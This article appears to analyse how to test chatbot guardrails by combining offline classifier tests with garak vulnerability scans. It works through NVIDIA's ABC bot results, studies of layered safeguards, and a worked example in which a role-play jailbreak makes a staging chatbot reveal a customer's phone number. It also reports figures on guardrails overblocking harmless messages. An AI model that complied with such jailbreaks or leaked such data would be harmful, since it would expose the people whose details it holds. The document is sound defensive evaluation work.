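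### Four scans of the ABC bot

NVIDIA started with the bare model and added one layer of protection at a time. The first layer was general instructions, a system prompt that describes the bot's job and tells it to admit when it doesn't know an answer.

The dialog guardrails came next. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* explains that the software finds stored example messages similar to the user's and prompts the LLM to name the user's intent. If the developer has written a path for that intent, the bot follows it. According to NVIDIA's *ABC Bot*, the sample bot uses such paths to avoid unwanted topics.

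The last layer was self-checking moderation. The software uses a separate call to the LLM to check whether the user's message should be blocked, and another to check the bot's reply. If either check returns yes, the bot sends a preset refusal.

garak groups related probes into modules. These are the protection rates for seven of the twelve modules in NVIDIA's table:

| Module | Bare model | Instructions added | Dialog guardrails added | Self-checks added |
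|---|---|---|---|---|
| malwaregen (writing malware) | 50.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 100% |
| knownbadsignatures (strings that security filters look for) | 4.0% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| leakreplay (repeating text from training data) | 76.8% | 85.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| lmrc (a mixture of risks, such as profanity) | 85.0% | 81.9% | 86.5% | 94.4% |
| continuation (completing offensive text) | 92.8% | 69.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
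| goodside (assorted tricks) | 32.2% | 32.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| dan (role-play jailbreaks) | 27.3% | 40.7% | 61.3% | 52.7% |

Protection against malware requests doubled from 50% to 100%, but the instructions alone added 42 of those 50 points, so the guardrails contributed little. AnyCode, the detector for this module, looks for code of any kind, so a bot that sticks to the employee handbook passes easily. That is fine for the ABC bot, as it would be for a car dealer's, but the 100% doesn't show that the bot can tell malware from ordinary code.

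The effect of the self-checks also varied widely by module. They removed all the remaining hits in malwaregen and leakreplay, about 60% of those in lmrc and none in goodside, while the number of hits in dan rose.

### The offline tests of the same kind of guardrail

In the offline test described earlier, NVIDIA's self-checking blocked 78 of 100 harmful prompts and allowed 97 of 100 harmless ones. NVIDIA used its "Simple" prompt, which asks the LLM whether a message would make a model break moderation policies, without defining those policies.

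NVIDIA also has a stricter prompt, called Complex. It instructs the LLM to block any message that meets at least one of ten conditions, including containing code, asking the bot to impersonate someone or using garbled language. In January 2024, NVIDIA tested the self-check on incoming messages with this prompt and compared it with Meta's Llama Guard on two public test sets. One of them, ToxicChat, has 10,165 messages, of which 730 are harmful.

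NVIDIA reports recall and precision but not the false positive rate, which is easy to derive. On ToxicChat the self-check had a recall of 0.85 and a precision of 0.16:

$$\text{harmful messages flagged} = 0.85 \times 730 \approx 620$$

$$\text{all messages flagged} = \frac{620}{0.16} \approx 3{,}880$$

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{3{,}880 - 620}{10{,}165 - 730} \approx 35\%$$

Precision is rounded to two digits, but NVIDIA's accuracy figure confirms the result. An accuracy of 66.5% means about 3,405 mistakes. The guardrail missed about 110 harmful messages, so the other 3,295 mistakes were false alarms, which is again 35% of the harmless messages. The same calculation works for the other results:

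| Test set | Guardrail | Recall | Precision | False positive rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Self-check, Complex prompt | 85% | 16% | 35% |
| ToxicChat | Llama Guard | 44% | 67% | 2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Self-check, Complex prompt | 88% | 47% | about 45% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Llama Guard | 66% | 73% | 11% |

(For the OpenAI set, NVIDIA gives the number of harmful messages as 552 but their share as 31.1%, which would be 522 of the 1,680. The false positive rates are about the same either way.)

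On ToxicChat, the self-check caught about 300 more harmful messages than Llama Guard but also wrongly flagged about 3,100 more harmless ones. NVIDIA calls the self-check's behaviour "overly defensive".

Some of these false alarms are probably disagreements about policy, since people trying out a public chatbot often ask for code or role-play, and the Complex prompt forbids both.

The scan could not have revealed any of this. NVIDIA acknowledges that the experiment "does not investigate if the guardrails also block legitimate user requests" and promises an analysis in a later release. The scan results do contain one hint of overblocking. Part of the leakreplay module prompts the bot to supply a name missing from a book passage. The bot gave the right name in about 21% of replies with dialog guardrails and in none with self-checks. NVIDIA's list of conditions does not obviously forbid such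 a request. The self-check may have classified the passages as garbled text, or it may simply block a lot.

NVIDIA's documentation describes a fault that would make the two tests give very different results. If the checking model is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, it can reach its output limit before it gives a verdict. By default, the self-checks then treat the empty verdict as unsafe and block the message. A bot with this fault would do very well in a scan even while refusing ordinary questions. A few harmless messages in an offline test would reveal the fault.

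NVIDIA also tested the dialog guardrails offline, without attacks, by measuring how often the software correctly identified the user's intent. With GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, it was right for 88% of 226 small-talk messages and 73% of 231 banking questions. These results suggest that a bot with many similar topics will sometimes follow the wrong dialog path, but they can't explain why the dialog guardrails helped against jailbreaks.

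### Which self-check prompt did the bot use?

The scan's 100% for malware and the offline test's 3% of harmless prompts blocked probably come from two different prompts, so together they don't establish that the ABC bot was both safe and usable.

NVIDIA describes the ABC bot as the finished product of its tutorial. The tutorial adds the self-check in *Input Rails*, using a prompt that sets out a company policy with ten rules. These rules are nearly the same as the ten conditions in the Complex prompt, though the tutorial's prompt is neither of the two standard ones. The closest offline result is therefore the Complex prompt's, which had a false positive rate of 35%.

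The Complex prompt does not exactly match the tutorial's policy. It blocks users who ask the bot for personal information, while the policy forbids users to share it. An employee who mentioned an operation while asking about sick leave might break that rule. The tutorial has also changed since 2023, as it now uses GPT-4o mini, which came out later. The prompt may have changed too, so the link between the scanned bot and the stricter policy is likely but not certain.

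Employees' questions to the ABC bot about holidays would look little like ToxicChat's messages, so 35% isn't an estimate for them either. NVIDIA changed both the prompt and the test data between its two offline tests, so it's unclear how much of the rise from 3% to 35% came from the prompt. Running the Simple prompt on ToxicChat would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the data.

### Why did protection against jailbreaks fall?

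Adding self-checks lowered the score for dan from 61.3% to 52.7%. This is odd, because a self-check can only block a message or replace a reply with a refusal, so it shouldn't make the bot more likely to comply.

Chance is one possible explanation for the drop. NVIDIA's *garak run* (2023), the full report of the scan with dialog guardrails, lists 15 dan probes. Each apparently had one prompt, which garak sent five times, and two detectors judged each reply. That makes 75 replies and 150 verdicts, of which 92 were passes. A score of 52.7% corresponds to 79 passes, so the drop is 13 verdicts.

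The variation within each prompt gives a rough idea of how much these scores vary by chance. If the run with self-checks varied about as much, two runs of an unchanged bot would typically differ by four or five points, whereas the drop here was nearly nine. A chance drop that large would be fairly unusual for a single module, but it would not be surprising to see one among the twelve modules in the table.

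The detectors offer a better explanation. Each probe has one detector that looks for a sign that the jailbreak worked, such as the role-play marker. The other detector, MitigationBypass, searches for phrases taken from ChatGPT's refusals and counts a hit if it finds none, according to garak's documentation. A reply that neither complies nor uses one of those phrases therefore passes the first detector and fails MitigationBypass.

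The scan with instructions only has a full report as well, also called *garak run* (2023). Adding up the verdicts in the two reports gives:

| Configuration | Passed the compliance detectors | Passed the refusal detector | Score for dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 52 of 75 | 9 of 75 | 40.7% |
| Instructions and dialog guardrails | 61 of 75 | 31 of 75 | 61.3% |

With dialog guardrails, the compliance detectors found 14 hits and the refusal detector found 44. At least 30 replies failed only because they lacked a refusal the detector recognized.

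If the self-checks blocked every jailbreak but MitigationBypass did not recognise the preset refusal ("I'm sorry, I can't respond to that" in NVIDIA's current documentation), all 75 replies would pass the compliance detectors and fail the refusal detector, for a score of 50%. The reported 52.7% is only four verdicts higher. This would also explain why dan was the only module to get worse when NVIDIA added self-checks, because MitigationBypass appears in no other module in the two full reports.

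This explanation is still conjecture. The dialog guardrails may have used the same preset refusal, and in that run the detector recognised 31 refusals of some kind. The dan score would also be close to 50% if a fault had made the bot return empty text instead of a refusal that the detector misread, because an empty reply contains neither a marker nor a refusal phrase. Most other modules would count empty text as safe, so a faulty bot could score 100% for malware. The scan log would settle the question. Asking the bot a few questions about holiday allowances during the scan would also have shown whether it was still answering.

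The full reports include another drop in protection that NVIDIA's table leaves out. In the glitch module, which tests how the bot handles strings that some models process strangely, protection fell from 43.6% to 4.8% when NVIDIA added dialog guardrails. This is probably because the detector counts a response as a failure unless it repeats the string, so refusals fail. The same detector gave one of the three goodside probes 0% in both reports. The other two scored 100% with the dialog guardrails, which left the goodside score at 66.7%.

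### The proposed update of 2026

In March 2026 NVIDIA proposed replacing these results with scans of the ABC bot on a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, apparently with garak 0.14.0. A copy of the documentation stored on 10 June 2026 still had the old table, so NVIDIA had not published the new results there three months later. Whether it has adopted them since is unclear. The preview version of NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* has 16 modules, including these:

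| Module | Bare model | Instructions added | Dialog guardrails added | Self-checks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| promptinject (prompt injection) | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| latentinjection (instructions hidden in other text) | 99% | 29% | 99% | 100% |
| malwaregen | 100% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| dan | 16% | 27% | 25% | 100% |
| topic (contentious subjects) | 45% | 13% | 45% | 47% |
| tap (jailbreaks refined by another LLM) | 0% | 11% | 0% | 11% |

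The self-checks bring all of the 16 modules except topic and tap to 100%. This time dan rises to 100%, so if the detector misread refusals in 2023, either the detector or the refusal has probably changed since.

The second column is much harder to believe. Adding instructions lowers protection in 12 of the 16 modules, and protection against prompt injection falls from 100% to 10%. Yet the text beside the table repeats the old claim that instructions can reduce the attack success rate. A system prompt can make a model behave worse, but the score returns to 100% in the next configuration, which keeps the instructions and adds dialog guardrails. The bare model's perfect score is also surprising, because only its training protects it from prompt injection.

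The first two columns may be the wrong way round. If they were swapped, instructions would help in 12 modules, and adding dialog guardrails to the instructions would leave 11 of the 16 scores unchanged. The malware score would rise from 54% to 100%, much as it rose from 50% to 92% in 2023. Six modules appear in both the old and new tables, and after a swap, instructions would move the score in the same direction in both tables for every module except dan.

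The bare bot may instead have often failed to answer, with garak counting its empty replies as safe. That fits the scores of 100% for malware and 0% for tap if the tap detector requires a refusal. But the bare bot scored 98% or 99% in three modules, so it must have produced some replies that the detectors flagged. The bot with dialog guardrails would also need to have nearly the same fault. A swap seems more likely, though neither explanation has been confirmed. Each of the full reports from 2023 names the configuration that garak scanned, so if the new reports do too, NVIDIA can easily check for a swap.

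### Averages and lower quartiles

The old and new percentages also appear to summarise the results differently. In 2023 garak averaged the results in each module. Newer versions by default take the lower quartile, the value that separates the worst quarter of the results from the rest.

The choice of statistic makes a large difference in the 2023 reports. The dan module has 30 results, one for each combination of probe and detector. For the bot with dialog guardrails, their mean is 61.3%, but their lower quartile is only 20% to 25%, depending on how it is calculated. For the bot with instructions only, the mean is 40.7% and the lower quartile is zero. The change of statistic alone could therefore produce a larger gap than the one between the 40.7% in the old table and the 27% in the new one. That gap does not show that Llama 3.3 was easier to jailbreak than GPT-3.5.

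The lower quartile is not always the stricter measure. With dialog guardrails, the ABC bot scored 0% on two of the eight lmrc probes, one for sexualised replies and one for replies that present the bot as human, but the module's mean was still 86.5%. The published figures fit an average over 18 results, ten of which came from a single profanity probe with ten detectors. An average over the eight probes would have been 74%.

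The lower quartile of those 18 results is 99% or 100%, because the complete failures all fall in the worst quarter. If the 2026 table uses this statistic, a module can score 100% even though the bot failed some of that module's probes every time.

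## Which failures does each test miss, and which do both miss?

NVIDIA's offline tests revealed false alarms that its scans of the ABC bot could not, but only the scans tested the assembled bot. Using both tests catches more failures than either alone but still misses some. The table applies to scans that attack the whole application with published probes and to offline tests that run each guardrail on an ordinary labelled collection.

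| Failure | Offline test | Scan | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application never calls the guardrail, or the guardrail is misconfigured or fails silently | Misses it | Can find it | Can find it |
| The application cuts or changes the text before the guardrail gets it | Misses it | Can find it | Can find it |
| A guardrail blocks harmless messages | Finds it | Misses it | Find it |
| The layers together refuse harmless messages that each would allow | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it |
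| Nobody knows which layer stopped an attack | Tests one layer | Misses it | Partly find it |
| A good guardrail hides a weak model | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it, unless the scanner also targets the bare model |
| Attackers adapt to the defence | Misses it | Mostly misses it | Mostly miss it |
| Attacks build up over long conversations, or arrive through documents and tools | Usually misses it | Usually misses it | Usually miss it |
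| Customers write in a less-tested language | Usually misses it | Usually misses it | Usually miss it |
| A harm has no label or probe | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it |
| Something changes after the test date | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it |

A scan can find a broken guardrail, but only if the model also complies with an attack. A chatbot whose model refuses every probe will pass whether or not its guardrail works.

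### Faults around the guardrail

An offline test can't show whether the live application ever calls the guardrail. Some of these gaps are by design, as with the agent described earlier whose tool calls bypassed its violence check. Microsoft has also documented default safety settings that cover every model in its Azure OpenAI service except Whisper, which transcribes speech. A dealer who accepted voice messages would have to make sure something checks the transcripts.

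Other gaps arise by accident and can last for weeks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant built on LLMs, with about 40 scheduled jobs, that had run continuously since March 2026. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the assistant was failing while every automated indicator showed that it was fine. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 checks of whether it still followed its operator's rules. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the assistant's output noticed about 70% of them. The longest-lasting failures were in the connections between components, where no test ran.

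In one incident, a component looked for a file it needed in three places, all of them wrong in production, and then ran without its filter for five days. The unit tests passed because the test files were laid out according to the same mistaken assumption. A guardrail that can't find its policy file could fail in the same way, and an offline test that supplies the file would miss the problem.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), a later report on the same system, adds that 67 of the checks had been running on empty strings for months. These checks were not guardrails on a model's text, but a guardrail that received an empty string would have the same problem, since it would find nothing to block and appear to work. Another fault in the report is closer to an offline test. An alert searched for a phrase showing that the LLM was unavailable, but the program it monitored had never written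 that phrase. The alert's unit test passed because the test itself supplied the phrase.

Wu looks for such faults by disabling the detectors. The system has a tool that checks the assistant's output for fabricated or garbled content, using fixed rules and, if one fires, an LLM judge. For each of six past failures, Wu switched off the one rule that was supposed to catch it and ran the tool again. If the tool still flagged the failure, the rule was not needed for it. If the tool had not flagged the failure even with the rule on, the rule did not work. The tool flagged all six failures with the rule on and none with it off.

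This proves that each rule matters for one known case. The rules caught none of the four fabrications that nobody had written a rule for. The evidence also comes from one system, whose operator built it and classified the incidents without outside reviewers, so the 70% is not a rate to expect elsewhere.

The dealer could do the same in the staging copy by sending a message the guardrail should block, once with the guardrail on and once with it off. The model must be willing to answer the message, because otherwise it will refuse both times and the results will look the same. The message could contain a harmless code word that the dealer has added to the guardrail's list of blocked terms. If the chatbot answers it while the guardrail is on, something between the chatbot and the guardrail is broken.

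Even a guardrail that runs correctly may have no effect if the application doesn't use its result. On the first day that Wu's tool was supposed to influence the assistant's quality score, it had no effect because the program added the tool's findings after preparing the text used for scoring. The reports that day wrongly indicated that the tool had influenced the score. A guardrail can also fail on a single request. Microsoft advises developers to check the content filter's result for errors, as well as whether the filter blocked anything. An application that skips the error check might treat an unfiltered message as clean.

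Some guardrails can ask for human review, and an offline test has to count that as either a catch or a miss. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gave four LLM judges 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. One judge, GPT-5.5, asked for review of 47. It missed 1.4% of the actions if a request for review counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. For a dealer with nobody to review the chatbot's emails, 9.8% is the relevant figure.

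The application can also cut or alter the text. Microsoft warns that API settings and application design can affect how its own filter behaves. In Liu's tests, described earlier, removing field names from tool outputs changed a guardrail's false positive rate by 13 points. Length limits can also keep text from reaching the model. In Wu's system, one program reported analysing 19 sources, although four had never reached the model. A test of a length limit had passed twice because its sample text was too short to reach the limit. Offline collections full of one-line prompts miss this problem for the same reason, and a scan finds it only if some of its probes are long enough.

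### Which layer stopped the attack?

When a scan finds no hits, the dealer might credit the guardrail with stopping attacks that the model would have refused anyway. Palo Alto Networks' *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* separates the guardrail's blocks from the model's refusals. The company's research team, Unit 42, compared the filters of three cloud platforms, using the same underlying model on each. The company sells products for protecting AI systems, and it did not name the platforms. It finished the tests before 10 March 2025, so the platforms have probably changed since.

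Unit 42 used 123 jailbreak prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, with every filter at its strictest setting. It tested the jailbreaks first with the input filters on and then with them off:

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input filter on** | | | |
| Jailbreaks the input filter blocked | 65 | 112 | 114 |
| Harmful replies | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Input filter off** | | | |
| Jailbreaks the model refused | 109 | 109 | 109 |
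| Further replies the output filter blocked | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Harmful replies | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| **Harmless prompts the input filter blocked (of 1,000)** | 1 | 6 | 131 |

(The study gives the number of jailbreaks that passed Platform 1's input filter as 51 in one place, although 65 blocked out of 123 leaves 58.)

With the input filters on, a scan using these prompts would report attack success rates of 4% for Platform 1 and 0% for Platforms 2 and 3. Platforms 2 and 3 would look equally good, although Platform 2 blocked six harmless prompts and Platform 3 blocked 131, 95 of them questions about mathematics.

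The scan would also not show how many of the blocked jailbreaks the model would have refused without the input filters. With those filters off, the model refused all but 14 of the 123 jailbreaks. Platform 2's input filter blocked 112 of the 123, so the model would have refused at least 98 of those by itself, assuming it responds the same way each time.

A scan of the running system can also miss a weak model if the filter in front of it blocks most attacks. Only 11 jailbreaks got past Platform 2's input filter. If the platform had replaced its model with one that complied with everything, the attack success rate on these prompts would have risen from 0% to at most 9%, even if the output filter had blocked nothing. But that model would comply with any attacker who found a way past the filters. An offline test of the filter would miss this too, because it doesn't involve the model.

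The number of attacks that a layer blocks depends on what the earlier layers let through. With the input filters on, the three output filters blocked two, one and zero replies. With the input filters off, they blocked replies to nine, 13 and eight of 14 jailbreaks (64%, 93% and 57%). Palo Alto Networks concludes that output filters often fail when the model does not refuse, but that conclusion rests on these 14 jailbreaks. The prompts had also succeeded in earlier tests, so the percentages don't describe attacks in general.

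A safeguard can block most attacks without making the chatbot much safer. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around two open models from 2023. On Llama 2, one of them, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations, blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts. But almost exactly the same attacks succeeded with it as without it, because Llama 2 would have refused most of the prompts it blocked. An offline test would have given this classifier a recall of 64%.

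### Why the scores cannot be multiplied

Suppose the dealer tests three layers separately. The input guardrail misses 10% of attacks, the model complies with 20%, and the output guardrail misses 25% of harmful replies. It is tempting to multiply:

$$0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.005 = 0.5\%$$

This is correct only if each layer does as well on the attacks that reach it as on attacks in general. But the attacks that get past the first layer may also be harder for the others. If the model complies with 60% of those, and the output guardrail misses 70% of the resulting replies, the attack success rate is

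$$0.10 \times 0.60 \times 0.70 = 0.042 = 4.2\%$$

Out of 10,000 attacks, 420 would succeed instead of 50, even though all three original scores were accurate. Those scores alone show only that the success rate is between 0% and 10%, the upper limit set by the input guardrail.

For two layers that receive the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed relate the joint miss rate to the correlation between the layers' misses. In slightly different notation, their formula is

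$$\text{joint miss rate} = ab + \rho\sqrt{ab\,(1-a)(1-b)}$$

Here a and b are the layers' own miss rates, and ρ is the correlation. When ρ is zero, the formula reduces to a times b.

Yang measured how far this assumption holds for checks on an agent's actions. The checks were four LLM judges and the rule layer of AgentTrust, the tool described earlier, which searches each action for 174 patterns. On the 560 actions that should have been blocked, two of the pairs did as follows, with reviews counted as catches:

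| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted by multiplying | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Rule layer and one of those models | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |

Each Claude model missed 59 actions, including about half of those the other missed, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two Claude models, this is ln 0.052 divided by ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of an independent layer. Judges from different companies did little better. GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model, which Yang compared on 431 of the actions, were together equivalent to at most 1.4 layers.

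Together, the rule layer and a judge came close to two full layers, presumably because the rules search for patterns while the judge reads for meaning, so they fail on different actions. Yang does not claim that they are independent, and the rules' and judges' misses overlapped more on another research team's set of risky commands, where every layer missed most cases. Making different mistakes also doesn't help if a layer makes too many of them. The rule layer missed 53% on one of Yang's three collections, which covers cloud systems.

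An offline test of one layer may also show an improvement that does nothing for the whole system. Adding a set of rules for cloud systems lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, with reviews counted as misses. But when Yang combined the rule layer with any three of the judges, the added rules caught nothing that the combination had missed without them.

Multiplying failure rates can also work for a filter and a model. On Unit 42's Platform 1, it predicts that about six or seven of the 123 jailbreaks would get past both the input filter and the model. Palo Alto Networks reports seven harmful replies, two of which the output filter blocked. With such small numbers, though, a moderate correlation between the filter's failures and the model's could easily go unnoticed.

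Layers can fail together without sharing a flaw, because some attacks are harder to stop. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same automated attack repeatedly against an unprotected model and found that it tended to succeed on the same requests. No two safeguards failed together measurably more often than two of those runs succeeded together. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the extra joint misses among the judges, depending on how it is measured. The cause hardly matters for the dealer, because the attack success rate is higher than the product of the layers' miss rates in either case.

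Multiplying the results of separate scans makes even less sense, because every attack success rate already includes the model's own refusals. Six of the safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested around Vicuna, the weaker of their two models, had attack success rates between 65% and 75%. Multiplying the six rates gives about 14%. A more cautious estimate is 47%, the share of requests for which an attack got past every safeguard in separate runs. When the researchers attacked all six safeguards together, the success rate was 57%.

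Some of that last gap may be due to chance, since an attack that happened to fail in just one of the six separate runs was not counted in the 47%. But the layers also interact. For instance, one safeguard changes the system prompt, so the next ones process a different conversation.

The interaction affects harmless messages too. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 100 harmless prompts to Vicuna with each of the seven safeguards in turn, and it refused 60 of them with at least one safeguard. With all seven in place, it refused 83, including 23 that it had answered with every safeguard individually. Offline tests of each guardrail can't find those 23 refusals, and neither can a scan that sends only attacks. To find them, the dealer would have to send harmless messages through the complete application.

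### What neither test covers

Neither an offline test nor an ordinary scan shows how well the chatbot would resist a skilled attacker who studies its defences and keeps changing approach. Even two automated attacks can give very different results. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards, a guard model, let through 3% of attacks by one method and 19% by another, although the second method tried far fewer prompts. A dealer who tested only with the first method would have thought the guard model blocked nearly all attacks.

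Most tests also assume that a user types one message and reads one reply. According to T Y and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, today's guardrails assume single-turn interactions, trusted input sources and text-only output. They are writing about agents that look for security holes, but the dealer's chatbot breaks the same assumptions when it reads documents and sends emails. A scanner that works through the chat window can't plant instructions in the dealer's documents unless the tester sets that up. And a stored example of a single message doesn't test whether the guardrails would catch a customer who builds up to a harmful request over 20 messages.

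Neither test shows how the guardrail handles a customer who writes in Spanish if the stored examples and the probes are all in English. The guardrail might also miss more attacks or block more harmless messages in Spanish. One developer's complaint on a Microsoft site, *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, describes significantly more false positives in French than in English. A single complaint does not establish a pattern, but the dealer could easily check for one by translating some of the test messages.

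Both tests also miss harms that nobody thought to include, such as the price quotes that the dealer forbids. Other failures don't show in the assistant's text. Wu labelled 24 incidents by whether a tool that reads the assistant's output could have detected them. Such a tool would have missed 16 of them because there was no faulty text for the user to see. For example, if the dealer's chatbot stopped sending confirmations for test drives, its replies might still look normal.

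Wu's tool flagged nothing during the 12 days it ran in its final configuration. Wu reports its precision for that period as undefined, because the result could mean either that there was nothing to catch or that the tool couldn't catch what was there.

Finally, a test result describes a system only as it was when the test ran, and the model that answers may not be the one requested. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches of test cases. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had answered. The older model judged 79% of the actions that should be blocked in one collection and 32% in another, so a comparison of the two collections would partly have been a comparison of two models.

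A newer model can miss more than an older one. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 38 in an early run and 21 in a later one. Sonnet 4.6's false alarms on the 379 harmless actions rose from 6 to 76 between those runs, apparently because Yang had presented the cases differently. If the dealer's guardrail relies on an LLM, the dealer should log which model answers each call and retest the guardrail when the model changes.

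### When both tests draw on the same data

An offline test and a scan can agree because they miss the same failures. Developers of guardrails, scanners and detectors all need examples of attacks, and many take them from the same public collections. Palo Alto Networks took its harmful prompts from a collection called JailbreakBench, and so did Alotaibi and Ahmed. If a guardrail's developers had trained it on that collection, it would do well in both studies, and the second good result would add little to the first.

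Suppose a guardrail catches 90% of attacks that resemble a public collection and 40% of other attacks. If the dealer's stored examples and the scanner's probes both come from the collection, the offline recall will be 90%, and the scan will probably find few hits. If half of the real attacks are of other kinds, the guardrail will catch only 65% of real attacks. Running both tests with more prompts from the collection would make the results look more certain but would not bring them closer to 65%.

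An LLM-based detector can make this worse because it does much the same job as an output guardrail. If both were trained on similar examples, the detector will often miss the same replies as the guardrail.

Suppose the detector misses 10% of harmful replies in general but half of those that get past the output guardrail. If 20 harmful replies get past the guardrail and reach the scanner, it will report about 10 of them, not the 18 expected from a 10% miss rate. Correcting for that rate would raise the estimate only to about 11. The figure of one half comes from Yang's two Claude models, which judged actions instead of replies, so the share of a given guardrail's misses that a given detector also misses could be larger or smaller.

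The dealer can measure the overlap by having an employee read some of the replies that both the guardrail and the detector passed. A different kind of detector may also help, as the rule layer did in Yang's tests. The dealer also needs some attack examples that don't come from a public collection, such as blocked messages from the chatbot's own logs and requests that employees invent while consulting the dealer's policy.

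## How are the two tests combined in practice?

The two tests are more useful when each supplies material for the other. A scan can find attacks that are missing from the stored examples, and an offline test can show whether a fix for those attacks would also block ordinary customers. The dealer can therefore run the tests in a repeating cycle.

### A working cycle

The dealer first decides how many harmless messages the chatbot may wrongly block. Suppose customers send 10,000 harmless messages a month and the dealer can put up with 100 false alarms. The limit for the whole application is then 1%. If it has an input guardrail and an output guardrail, each can have a false positive rate of up to 0.5%, because together they can't block more than the sum of what each blocks alone. (This assumes that neither guardrail changes what the other receives.) The cycle then has eight steps:

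1. Test each guardrail offline and choose a threshold that keeps its false positive rate within the limit.
2. Scan the bare model and then the whole application, with the same probes and settings.
3. For every attempt, log each guardrail's verdict and whether the model refused.
4. Read the hits, discard the detector's mistakes, and rerun the real hits to see how often they work.
5. Add some of the confirmed hits to the offline test set and hold the rest back.
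6. Repair or retune whatever let the attacks through, and test the guardrails offline again.
7. Scan again with the held-back attacks and with probes that played no part in the repair.
8. Send the harmless messages through the complete application.

OWASP advises testers to confirm that each control works under normal conditions before they attack it. Otherwise they can't distinguish a control that fails under attack from one that never worked.

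The log has to come from the application, because the scanner receives only the final reply. In a staging copy, the dealer can also set every guardrail to record its verdict without blocking anything, as Microsoft's annotate-only setting does. Every attack then reaches every layer, so one scan shows roughly what any combination of layers would have stopped. The dealer still needs a scan with blocking on to check whether the application acts on the verdicts.

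Rerunning the hits before the repair matters because which prompts succeed is partly luck. Suppose 200 prompts each have a 10% chance of success and the scanner sends each one once. About 20 will succeed. If the dealer changes nothing and sends those 20 again, only about two will succeed, which looks like a 90% improvement. It is fairer to send each successful prompt perhaps 20 times before the repair and 20 times after it, without counting the original success.

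### One hit, from the scan to the repair

Suppose a role-play jailbreak gets the staging copy, which holds only invented customers, to reveal a customer's phone number. An employee confirms that the number belongs to one of them. The prompt works in six of 20 further attempts.

OWASP also has testers judge how much harm a successful attack would do. If an attack succeeds but sets off an alert, the risk may be acceptable, depending on how quickly someone can respond. An alert would not help much here, since the attacker would already have the number.

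According to the log, the input guardrail scored the message 0.42, below its threshold of 0.5, and the model complied. The output guardrail is supposed to mask phone numbers, but the log contains no result from it.

The tester now runs the stored message and reply through the two guardrails offline. The input guardrail scores the message 0.42 again, so it did miss the attack. The output guardrail masks the number correctly, so the fault there must lie in the application. A developer finds that the application skips the output check whenever a reply follows a search of the customer database.

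The output problem needs a change to the application's code. More examples in the offline set would not have helped. Lowering the input guardrail's threshold to 0.4 would catch this attack, but it would also raise false alarms on 1,500 ordinary messages from six (0.4%) to 27 (1.8%), well over the limit of 0.5%. The dealer instead rewrites the guardrail's instructions to cover requests for other people's details. The new version gives the attack a score of 0.81 and wrongly flags seven of the 1,500 messages, just under 0.5%.

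The prompt now fails 20 times out of 20. If it still had a 30% chance of success on each try, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be less than 1 in 1,000, so the repair has worked against this prompt. Testers then run new role-play probes and the held-back attacks to check whether it works against others.

The last step shows that a customer who asks for the showroom's phone number now gets a masked one, because the output guardrail checks replies it used to miss. The offline test did not reveal this because none of its stored replies contained the showroom's number. The dealer adds the number to a list of exceptions and the customer's question to the harmless set.

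Adding hits to the offline set makes it harder, which complicates comparisons over time. Suppose the old guardrail caught 180 of 200 stored attacks, a recall of 90%. If the dealer adds 20 attacks that the guardrail missed, recall falls to 180 of 220, or 82%, even though the guardrail hasn't changed. To compare the old guardrail with a new version, the dealer should therefore run both on the same version of the test set.

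### Reading the two results together

Once someone has confirmed the hits by hand, the table shows where to look first. A good offline result has high recall and a tolerable false positive rate.

| | Few hits in the scan | Many hits in the scan |
|---|---|---|
| **Good offline result** | No known problem. Try held-back attacks, and send harmless messages through the application. | Suspect the integration, or attacks unlike the stored examples. Run the hits through the guardrail offline. |
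| **Bad offline result** | Suspect model refusals, weak probes or a chatbot that refuses everything. Scan the bare model and send harmless messages. | The guardrail misses attacks and the model complies. Improve or replace the guardrail, then scan again. |

When the offline result is good but the scan result is bad, testing the scan's attack on the guardrail offline can separate the two likely causes, as in the phone number example. If the guardrail flags the attack offline, the application probably didn't call it, changed the text or ignored the verdict. If the guardrail misses the attack offline too, the stored examples need more attacks of that kind.

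A bad offline result with a good scan is harder to explain. Sending harmless messages through the application quickly shows whether it refuses everything. If it answers them normally, the next step is to compare its scan with the scan of the bare model. Many hits on the bare model and few on the application suggest that the system prompt or another guardrail is blocking the attacks. Few hits on both suggest either that the model refuses the attacks by itself or that the probes are weak. The tester can check this by sending the same probes to a model known to comply easily. If that model also produces few hits, the problem is in the probes or the detector.

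The offline result may also be bad because the labels don't match the dealer's policy, in which case the guardrail may not need repair.

### Tuning to known probes

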